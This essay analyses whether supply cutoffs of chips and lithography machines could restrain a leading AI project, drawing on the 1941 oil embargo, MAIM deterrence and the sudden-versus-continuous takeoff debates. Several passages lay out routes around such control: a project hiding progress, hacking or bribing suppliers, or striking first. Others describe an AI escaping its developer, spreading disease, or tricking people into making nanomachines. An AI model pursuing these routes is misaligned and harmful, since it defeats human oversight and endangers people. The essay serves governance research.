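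Japan therefore attacked well before the shortage could stop its forces. On the longer estimates of its stocks, it still had more than a year's normal supply of oil. Its leaders had time to negotiate, but they also had a reason to hurry, because each month of talks left them with less oil for a war. JACAR's *Data commentary*, from a Japanese government archive, describes a growing belief in the army that Japan was running out of resources.

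Japan could have regained access to American oil by leaving China and Indochina and giving up its alliance with Germany, but its leaders would not accept those terms. Record points out that even if Japan had agreed, it would still have depended on American oil, and Washington could have used the same threat to demand Manchuria or Korea next. The United States, as the country making the threat, had a commitment problem because it could not credibly promise to make no further demands.

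Historians disagree about whether the United States meant to cut off oil entirely. In Record's account, President Roosevelt intended to keep some oil flowing and tighten the supply from time to time. Officials at the State and Treasury departments then refused every licence, and Roosevelt chose not to overrule them when he found out. Lehmann (2009) concludes instead that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy dating from soon after the First World War.

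Accounts of the embargo on Japan also disagree about how far it caused the war. Record mainly blames Japanese expansion, but thinks the embargo, which was meant to deter Japan, provoked it. Okazaki and Okubo describe a cycle in which Japan seized territory to become self-sufficient, the West responded with sanctions, and the sanctions made self-sufficiency seem more urgent. A Japanese vice admiral quoted in Wolborsky's *Choke Hold* (1994) gave the loss of oil imports as the reason for going to war.

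### What a buyer expects to happen

The political scientist Dale Copeland used this case in his book *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). In his *trade expectations theory*, dependence encourages peace when a state expects trade to continue, and can lead to war when it expects to be cut off. Suppose trade raises a country's output from 100 to 110. If the country specialises and then loses the trade, its output might fall to 85, because it has given up industries that it now needs. It would then lose 25 units of output, more than the 10 it gained from trade.

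Copeland argues that without the oil embargo, Japan would still have gone to war in 1941, but against the Soviet Union. In his account, Roosevelt kept the sanctions in place knowing that they would lead Japan to attack southward instead.

Copeland defended the book against three reviewers in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016). Patrick Shea asked why Japan had not attacked before it lost its oil, if expectations mattered so much. Copeland replied that states try to restore trade first, and that Japan made three diplomatic attempts in 1941. Benjamin Fordham thought the theory neglected domestic politics, because political assassinations had helped leave Japan with uncompromising leaders and a different group might have chosen differently.

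Copeland finds that his theory at least partly explains 65% of 40 episodes of great-power conflict since 1790. Fordham objects that Copeland studied crises, wars and the periods leading up to them, and so left out rivals that stayed at peace. The 65% therefore does not measure how often a threatened buyer turns to force. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, add that work like Copeland's does not trace expectations of trade to objective features of the international system, which makes them hard to predict.

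If Copeland is right, an AI project might react to a cutoff that nobody has formally threatened. Its leaders would only need to read that governments were discussing one. A project that trusted its suppliers would have a reason to behave well, to keep receiving chips.

The comparison with Japan exaggerates the danger in some ways. Japan had a powerful navy and could capture oil wells nearby, whereas a company has no navy, and a state that captured TSMC's factories would still need ASML's parts and engineers to keep them running. Chips also last much longer than oil. Japan expected to run out of oil within two years, while an AI project would still have at least 91% of its chips after a year without deliveries. The project would have less reason to strike quickly, though it would still be falling behind its rivals.

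### What a threatened project could do

In the 18-month example, the cutoff starts in month 6 and begins to constrain the project in month 12. Each of the project's possible responses changes a different part of that timetable.

| Response | Effect on a later cutoff |
|---|---|
| Stockpiling | Takes longer to bind |
| Hiding progress | Starts later, because outsiders notice later or doubt the evidence |
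| Buying or replacing suppliers | Causes a smaller shortage, or none |
| Seeking the host state's protection | Loses its fastest lever, and allies find it harder to agree |
| Speeding up | Has less time to work |
| Striking first | May be impossible to carry out, or may gain more support |

Stockpiling works best against a threat made long in advance. If outsiders make the threat in month 5 and carry it out in month 6, the project has a month to prepare, but newly ordered processors take about four months to arrive. The project could buy only processors that were already in production or in someone else's warehouse. A standing law that specified years ahead what would trigger a cutoff would give the project much more time to stockpile.

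Hiding progress can backfire, because a project that conceals its strength cannot use that strength to deter a cutoff. Fearon describes this difficulty in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russia refused to compromise because it underestimated Japan's army, and Japan could not correct the mistake without revealing how it planned to win. An AI project might similarly want outsiders to believe that it could survive a cutoff, but proving it might alarm them into imposing one.

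A project can weaken a coalition by buying one of its members. In the earlier example, a project needed 10% of the world's supply of a part but got only half of that when suppliers with 95% of output refused to sell. If it first bought a coalition member with 3% of world output, its shortfall would drop from half to a fifth. Governments could block the purchase, and where one company has the whole market, there is no small supplier to buy.

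The host state could make the project safer from foreign pressure by guaranteeing its electricity and lobbying foreign suppliers on its behalf. In return, it would probably demand more control, so the project would depend on one government instead of many outsiders. Other countries might also see a company's research as a national bid for power, which would give their armed forces an interest in it.

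Speeding up helps the project less if the threat comes late. If the project worked a quarter faster from month 5, it would finish in about month 15 instead of month 18, so a cutoff that took effect in month 12 would still come about three months before it finished. But the project might gain that speed by skipping safety tests, which could leave outsiders in more danger even if the cutoff succeeded.

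China's response to American chip controls is the best evidence about the milder options. Besides stockpiling machines and chips, China has paid for domestic replacements. Its national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. China was therefore already seeking self-sufficiency years before the broad controls of 2022, though the controls probably strengthened that drive. Progress has been slow in lithography, the hardest stage of chipmaking.

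China also restricted its own exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, but it did not go to war over chips. It had less reason to than Japan did, because Chinese developers could still rent foreign chips, buy smuggled ones and copy better models, and nobody had demanded that China give up conquered territory to get its supplies back. A faster and more complete cutoff would leave a project with fewer mild options.

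Striking first can unite outsiders who might otherwise have argued for months. An AI project could try to hack its suppliers or disable the agencies preparing the cutoff, but the attack would also be clear evidence that the project was dangerous. Japan's attack won it the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies within months. American submarines then sank the ships that carried the oil home. This blockade stopped imports completely, which the embargo had not done, but only by April 1945, after more than three years of war.

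### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States that cannot withhold a project's supplies might threaten to damage the project instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. It argues that any state that seeks sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished.

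*Superintelligence Strategy* describes increasingly severe actions that states could take against a rival's AI project. The first is spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants come next, then physical attacks, then wider hostilities. Refusing to sell chips is milder than any of the attacks, and outsiders can reverse it more easily.

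Hendrycks and colleagues think a project could not protect itself well enough to remove the threat. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could still recruit insiders, hack the site or sabotage it during construction. They therefore say MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers, even without a treaty.

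They nonetheless propose that states keep it stable by telling one another what they would do at each step, putting large data centres far from cities, and agreeing not to fortify them. They also propose that states use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves customers. AI systems might carry out some inspections and report whether a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets.

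MIRI and Delaney doubt that such threats would come early enough, or do enough damage, to make a state back down. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, expect security agencies to understand the stakes. Hendrycks and colleagues would also count a delay as a partial success, because they expect the standoff only to postpone superintelligence.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on timing. A country with submarines can wait, because it can still retaliate after being attacked, but sabotage has to come before the project succeeds. Each side may therefore fear that it is about to lose its last chance to act, and Fearon and Powell expect bargaining to fail under those conditions. Sabotage also fails as a warning to stop if it is covert and looks like an ordinary bug.

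AI models have become much better at breaking into well-secured networks since Hendrycks and colleagues wrote, which makes sabotage by hacking more plausible. But the leading project would probably have the best model and could use it for defence.

### The race that invites an attack

The case for racing to superintelligence usually assumes that whoever gets it first will have a decisive military advantage and that rival states understand this. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would be self-defeating. If a rival understands that it is about to lose its nuclear deterrent, it has good reason to attack the project first.

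A racing state could avoid that danger in three ways, and Katzke and Futerman find a problem with each. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence can do, but that contradicts the second assumption. It might keep the project secret, but the project would probably be too big to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win the race themselves, in which case the racing state could not count on winning. Even a winner might lose control of its AI, or whoever controlled the AI might take over the government.

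Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would rather race whatever the other does. Suppose a state values shared restraint at 10, racing alone at 8, a race between both at 3, and holding back while its rival races at 0. The state does better to hold back if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will.

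The argument depends on how well states can check on each other. Katzke and Futerman expect that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI because the project would be separate from the rest of the economy. That looks optimistic, because the leading companies use the same kinds of chips for products and research, and inspectors would probably need access to the companies' internal records.

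### Threats that leave room for restraint

A threatened cutoff can make restraint more or less attractive, depending on whom it seems likely to hit. The table uses the same illustrative values, with the other two still at 3 and 0.

| Situation | Value of shared restraint | Value of racing alone | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 10 | 8 | 60% |
| Outsiders will cut off only a state that races | 10 | 6 | 43% |
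| Outsiders may cut off a state even if it holds back | 7 | 6 | 75% |

In the second row, the threat makes racing less rewarding, so a state needs less trust in its rival. In the third row, the threat is just as severe for a state that races, but restraint no longer guarantees supplies, so the state needs more trust than it would with no threat.

A clear trigger helps keep a threat in the second row, because the project knows what it has to avoid. The size of the demand probably matters too. In 1945 France had only to withdraw from one Italian valley to get its American supplies back, and it did. In 1941 Japan would have had to give up most of what it had conquered since 1937. The cases differ in too many other ways to prove this, but a project would presumably find it easier to cancel one training run than to give up its lead permanently.

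The evidence for gradual steps is mixed. In 1941 the State Department believed that restricting oil without cutting it off had helped gain two years, which the United States used to strengthen its Pacific defences. Okazaki and Okubo cite the historian Akio Watanabe, who thought such half-measures had confused Japan about American intentions. The half-measures strengthened the hawks in Tokyo, who argued that Japan could cope with sanctions long enough to seize supplies of its own.

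Restraint also has to bring a lasting reward. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and accepted inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The time it would have needed to produce enough material for a bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. This fits Fearon's suggestion that a rising state may avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. But the United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the following year.

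An AI project would have similar reasons to doubt a promise of future chips. Outsiders could make the promise more believable by delivering some of the chips as soon as inspectors confirmed that the project had stopped a dangerous run. Suppliers in several countries could also sign separate contracts, with money held in escrow that would go to the project if the suppliers stopped deliveries without cause. The project could place some of its chips in data centres abroad, where other governments could switch them off. Each side would then lose something immediately if it broke the agreement, so neither would have to rely on the other's good intentions after the balance of power had changed.

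## Why sudden-takeover and continuous-takeoff views disagree about physical leverage

People who agree about how long a data centre can run without spare parts may still disagree about whether outsiders could stop a leading AI project, because they differ over what the project could achieve before the shortage began to limit it. In a *sudden takeover*, one project goes from ordinary to overwhelming capability over days to months. In a *continuous takeoff*, many projects share the progress, which passes through stages that outsiders can see.

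Continuous progress can be fast. The economist Robin Hanson, a leading critic of the sudden view, suggested in 2008 that machine intelligence might make the world economy double every month, or even every week. But he expected most of the economy to speed up together. Suppliers would then have very little calendar time, though their own factories and AI systems would be improving about as fast as the leader's.

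### Routes around the suppliers

In one version of the sudden view, suppliers would have too little time to use their leverage. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, Bostrom's main argument for a decisive strategic advantage is that an AI might go from near-human to dramatically superhuman intelligence in days or even hours, leaving existing institutions effectively no time to stop it. Even the 90 minutes the US government gave Anthropic in June 2026 would be a substantial part of a takeoff that lasted hours.

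In another version, a highly intelligent AI finds a route around the known chokepoints. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gave the best-known example in a 2008 essay, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. An AI works out how to design proteins and emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes them to order. It then pays, blackmails or tricks someone into mixing the vials that arrive by courier. The mixture forms tiny machines, which build better ones. The laboratory and the courier are both suppliers, but neither knows that withholding its services would matter, and refusing to sell lithography machines would make no difference.

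The first step looks easier now than it did in 2008, because AI can predict the shapes of most proteins. But nobody has shown that an AI could design self-building machines without years of experiments.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, tell a slower story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it and spreads an engineered disease. People give AI more computing power to search for cures, and robots replace the workers who have died. Sable depends on human industry for much of the story, but the disease gives people an urgent reason to keep supplying it. Lawfare's review calls the book's thesis unproven, partly because the book does not settle whether a hostile AI would succeed or what would happen before the first superhuman AI. Both gaps matter for a cutoff, because outsiders would have to act before then.

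The sudden view includes both people who expect the first developer of superintelligence to dominate everyone else and people who expect the AI to escape its developer's control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) separates these groups, but both expect similarly fast progress. The first group thinks AI might remove a bottleneck in chips or energy by speeding up the design and production of better chips. Design could plausibly become very fast, but production takes place in factories owned by companies such as TSMC, which could refuse to make the new chip and currently take months to fill an order.

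Epoch AI splits the sudden view into two claims. The first is that AI would quickly become much better once it had automated AI research, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second is that enough highly capable AIs could build radically new technologies within a couple of years. Epoch AI is less sure of this, because the time would depend on how hard each technology was to develop. If only the first claim is true, the project would have much better AI but would still depend on the same chips and suppliers.

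Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* describes a way to connect the two claims. AI would first become superintelligent at AI research inside a data centre, then invent a learning algorithm that needed no more examples of a task than a person does. The project could gather those examples from the real world in a few months. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that AI needs decades of data from every job. During those months, the project would depend on outsiders for access to workplaces, but it would need little of what chip suppliers control.

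### Growth that draws on everyone else

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about these questions on a shared blog in 2008, in the AI-Foom debate. Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor. As long as each neutron released fewer than one further neutron on average, the reaction died out. When the average reached 1.0006, the reaction sustained itself and doubled every two minutes. He thought AI could cross a similar threshold inside a single project, with little outward sign beforehand.

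Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small innovations, and that no team makes more than a tiny share of them. A capable AI would need a large store of knowledge and tools, and its developer would get most of them by trading with others. On this view, a project that stopped trading would fall behind, so its suppliers would have leverage even if they made nothing as scarce as an EUV machine.

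The researcher Paul Christiano made the continuous view easier to test in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means average growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly weaker one that is already extremely useful. His "slow" takeoff would therefore transform the economy earlier than a fast one, and suppliers would find the change hard to miss.

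The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and the long process of organisations adopting that product and rearranging their work around it. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will persuade people or forecast events much better than trained people using ordinary tools. If they are right, an AI could not easily persuade an unwilling supplier to cooperate.

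Their argument is strongest for hospitals, factories and other places where mistakes are dangerous, and weakest for an AI company's own research. The company can adopt its newest model without asking a regulator or rebuilding a factory. Anthropic rapidly handed over part of its research to Claude in 2026, which shows that adoption can be quick in the industry where it would matter most for a software intelligence explosion.

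Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrases the continuous view as predicting that no project will gain a decisive advantage, because others will always be only slightly less powerful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain why a small gap might not be enough. Perhaps an AI at capability level 30 could dominate rivals at level 15, but not rivals at level 29. A project with a six-month lead would then have to gain a level every 12 days to be 15 levels ahead. If each level took six months, the project would need a lead of seven and a half years.

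The same lead in months can be harmless or decisive, depending on how fast AI is progressing. The seven-month average lag between Chinese and American models fits the continuous view. But if both countries' progress became 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimated that Anthropic's had, a seven-month lag would represent as much progress as 13 months did before.

### The exchange between Kokotajlo and Davidson

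Davidson's Forethought essay concluded that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology. Kokotajlo argued in a 2025 exchange with Davidson in the essay's comments that this was too cautious. He said even a small country could do it with a large enough head start in the intelligence explosion. He thought a head start of years would certainly be enough, and months might be.

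He made exceptions for a physical attack on the country by the rest of the world and for a "super strong" trade embargo or blockade. But he said even an embargo might not work, depending on how much industry and raw material the country needed to start an advanced robot economy. So he allowed for physical leverage at the start, though he was unsure how long it would last.

Kokotajlo and Davidson first disagreed about copying. Kokotajlo argued that human engineers need about the same time to dismantle and imitate a product no matter how fast its inventors work, so if a country was progressing at 100 times the normal speed, its products would be obsolete before foreigners could copy them. He also argued that spying would become harder, because AIs would do the secret work, leaving no human employees to recruit. Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as invention does, since the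 copier would have the same kind of AI and could also examine the product.

Davidson and Kokotajlo had imagined different situations. Davidson assumed that the United States reached superintelligence first, that China was six months behind, and that Europe used AI from both. Kokotajlo assumed that only the leader had superintelligence. He conceded that if other countries had their own superintelligent workforces, technology might spread almost 100 times as fast. Davidson conceded that a six-month gap could be enormous. He thought that in AI 2027, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, it might equal a millionfold difference in effective computing power, or roughly 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He accepted that a German company using Chinese AI might then copy too slowly to catch up.

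A millionfold gain in six months is tenfold every month, or a doubling about every nine days. If a project's chips would otherwise have doubled every seven months, about eight days of software progress at that rate would make up for losing six months of chip growth. A chip cutoff would be nearly useless once such an explosion had begun, unless the shortage also stopped the experiments that produced the gains.

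Kokotajlo's own example suggests that hardware can still matter. He first imagined that Israel was six months ahead but had 5% of the world's computing power, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He dropped that version because he expected the United States to catch up quickly with so many more chips, and assumed only that Israel had superintelligence and the United States needed six more months to get it. Outsiders who kept a small project short of chips before its takeoff might therefore make its lead easier to close.

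They also disagreed about what would follow the software explosion. Davidson thought software progress would eventually run out. Laggards would then get AI about as good as the leader's and might have years to catch up in industry. Kokotajlo agreed that this could happen if industry grew slowly, but he expected the software and industrial explosions to overlap. He thought that by the time rivals closed a six-month gap, the leader might have more than half of the world's economy, at least in the parts that mattered for growth. If everything moved 100 times as fast, he reasoned, a six-month lead would equal 50 years, and he asked what a modern Israeli army could do to an American one from 50 years earlier.

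That comparison assumes that the leader can build the weapons as quickly as it designs them. Davidson agreed that a leader could outgrow the world if it acquired most of the world's useful physical capital within six months of the end of the software explosion. He did not know whether machines could multiply that fast, and after revising his calculation of the race for capital, he still thought a single company probably would not acquire that much in time.

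Davidson next objected that existing companies, whose knowledge and machines would help a leader grow faster, might demand a large share of the profits. ASML, for example, could refuse a poor offer, wait six months and deal with the second-placed AI company. If the leader tried to do without ASML, that company could team up with ASML and recover some of the lost ground.

Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence would get around ASML's monopoly. It could hack or buy ASML, bribe its employees or even its board, or pay its suppliers enough to switch sides. He thought the AI company could then build its own machines in less than six months. He accepted that ASML was close to the best example of a monopoly facing the AI company, but argued that makers of robots, raw materials and most other goods would find it much harder to hold out together.

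Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because companies like ASML keep secrets in employees' heads and on offline computers. He thought that going to ASML's suppliers would delay the leader by many months, because ASML's factories contain years of those suppliers' output. He conceded that ASML's position would be weaker if AI was extraordinarily good at strategy and persuasion, and weaker still if the leader sabotaged its rivals for years, since ASML would then have no other AI company to wait for. Davidson thought this was probably Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

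Davidson has the better case about how long it would take to replace ASML. China's long struggle to build EUV machines supports him, although its engineers have not had a superintelligence to help them. But Davidson was describing ASML bargaining for a better price. A cutoff would require ASML to refuse every price, and a monopolist that wins half of the leader's profits would presumably deliver the machines. Refusing to trade would also matter in Kokotajlo's account of how a company would grow, because the company would sell drugs, software and entertainment to buy raw materials and labour, and in its first months it would still need people to sell to it.

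Suppliers would have almost nothing to do if superintelligences could develop something like molecular machines in under three months, using existing laboratories around the world. Kokotajlo put the chance of this between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%. Kokotajlo called AI 2027's picture of industrial growth an "extremely unconfident best guess". The two left open how far software would progress, how fast robots could then multiply, how long the leader would keep its monopoly, and whether suppliers could hold on to their share of the gains.

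### What nuclear weapons would change

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised a different objection with Davidson, that even a country that outgrew everyone else might be unable to dominate a country with nuclear weapons. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States cannot impose its will on either. Their *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, protects them.

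Davidson agreed that his essay had overlooked this. He replied that such a large economic lead would bring a large technological lead, which would probably let the leader remove its rivals' second-strike capability at some point, though he called this speculative. Another participant thought that a country with most of its industry in space could eventually survive a nuclear attack, but not until 50 years after the software explosion.

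In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to defeat a second strike. A state could destroy all of its rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build much better missile defences. Submarines make the first especially hard because they move quietly through a huge ocean, and one that escapes might carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker also could not test its plan in advance. British submarines carry letters that may contain orders to retaliate if the government has been destroyed.

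Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the outcome depends on whether AI gives one state new abilities faster than its rivals can respond. A fast takeoff could open "windows of vulnerability". *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes a similar point about missiles, which improved in small enough steps that neither superpower could ever fully overturn deterrence. The United States might have been able to if it had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also argues that a large enough AI lead could undermine deterrence.

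A supply cutoff could help protect deterrence from some of these threats. Covering the oceans with sensors or building thousands of interceptors would take a lot of hardware, which rivals could see and suppliers could refuse to provide. Winter-Levy warns that a breakthrough in analysing existing intelligence would be much less visible. It would also need few new supplies, since a project could run the analysis on the chips it already had.

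If nuclear deterrence holds, outsiders have more time to make a cutoff work, because having the best AI would not immediately let the project dominate its nuclear-armed rivals. But the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, which control the main foreign chokepoints, have no nuclear weapons and rely mainly on the United States for protection. If the leading project were American and had its government's support, these countries would be trying to restrain a project backed by the government that protects them.

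### Leads that fade and leads that grow

Outsiders can start measuring before they choose between the sudden and continuous views. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely each uses AI, and hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Imitation and the difficulty of investing quickly counteract these effects. Even a modest lead can grow into lasting dominance if the forces that widen the gaps are stronger, but the follower catches up if they are weaker.

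A cutoff can succeed without stopping the project. Suppose these feedbacks widen the leader's lead by 12% a month while copying narrows it by 8%. The lead then grows by 4% a month and doubles in about a year and a half. If a cutoff weakened the feedbacks from 12% to 7%, the lead would shrink by 1% a month, even though the leader's AI was still improving.

The cutoff has to come early, however. In the same example, a 10% lead would take about three years to grow to 40%, but after the cutoff it would take more than 11 years to shrink back to 10%. Across thousands of simulations, Sytsma also found that the follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small.

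In Sytsma's model, a leader can gain lasting dominance without an intelligence explosion, through wider use and reinvestment alone. The follower can delay or prevent that kind of dominance by intervening, while an intelligence explosion is generally hard to alter once it is under way. Chip cutoffs act on hardware and investment, so they should work best against the slower route. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that nobody loses control of it. Its results show how the feedbacks interact, but not how strong they are in reality.

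### An awkward result for each side

Outsiders have time for a cutoff when progress is slow, but they have a strong reason to start one only when progress is too fast to leave them time. The table uses the earlier example of a supplier state that values its loss from domination at $5 trillion and would pay $50 billion for a cutoff. The middle row repeats that example, and all the percentages are hypothetical.

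| Kind of progress | Chance of domination without a cutoff | Share of that danger a cutoff removes | Expected benefit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and widely shared | 1% | 80% | $40 billion | −$10 billion |
| Fast, over a year or two | 10% | 40% | $200 billion | $150 billion |
| Sudden, over days or weeks | 50% | 1% | $25 billion | −$25 billion |

The cutoff is worth its cost only in the middle row, where the danger is real and the shortage can still take effect in time. If the state estimated its loss at $50 trillion instead, the cutoff would be worth its cost in all three rows, even though it would remove only a hundredth of the danger from a sudden takeover.

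People who expect a sudden takeover can also support using physical leverage before it begins. Yudkowsky and Soares are among the people most convinced that suppliers could not stop a superintelligence, yet they want some of the strictest controls on chips. They propose an international ban on owning more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring, because they want to use physical leverage while it still exists. But governments would have to accept the burden of these controls before they saw the danger, based on a theory that predicts little warning.

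A continuous takeoff would give outsiders visible stages at which to intervene, but they may see little reason to, because at each stage the project may look like one successful company among several. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to restrict the spread of AI, partly because leaving it in a few hands creates single points of failure, and would rather make society more resilient. That advice fits a world in which no project can dominate, but if they are wrong about that, outsiders who follow it may miss the chance to cut the project off.

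A leader that gains dominance slowly could also have many countries on its side. According to the Forethought essay, the most likely way for a leader to outgrow others is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on AI chips. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would then be part of the dominant group. The countries with the most to fear would control few of the chokepoints, so having plenty of time to cut off supplies would not help them much.

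### What would count against each view

Some of the disputed facts should become clearer while a cutoff is still possible. Outsiders can already compare rival models on the same tests and watch whether progress keeps accelerating as AI does more of the research. Growth in world output is a slower signal. If AI came to do nearly all AI research while the world economy still grew by about 3% a year, the world would not have had the visible warning Christiano expects. Evidence about molecular machines and nuclear deterrence might come too late to use.

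| Disputed fact | Sudden view expects | Would count against it | Continuous view expects | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress after AI automates AI research | Overwhelming capability within days to months | AI does nearly all the research for a year or more, and progress does not speed up | Steady gains, or fast gains that many projects share | One project keeps accelerating while its rivals do not |
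| The leader's advantage | A lead of a few months becomes decisive | Rivals match each new ability within weeks, even as progress speeds up | Several projects stay close together | The gap on common tests widens over several generations of models |
| Warning from the economy | Little change before the takeover | World output grows by about 19% a year for four years | Large economic effects before overwhelming capability | AI far surpasses human researchers while world growth stays near 3% |
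| Replacing a supplier such as ASML | Less than six months | A rich project with superhuman AI still has no working EUV machine after two years | Many months or years | An AI-designed replacement makes advanced chips within six months |
| Inventing radically new machines | A few well-chosen experiments | Superhuman AIs still need years of trial and error | Long testing in many laboratories and factories | An AI's first designs for a new kind of machine mostly work |
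| Cooperation from people and companies | AI can persuade, bribe or trick its way to supplies | Trained staff reliably resist the best AI in realistic tests | Suppliers keep their bargaining power | AI persuades such staff to break the rules far more often than human experts do |
| Nuclear deterrence | Fails soon after one side gains superintelligence | Submarines stay hidden for years after that | Survives, because rivals have time to respond | One state can suddenly track all of a rival's submarines |
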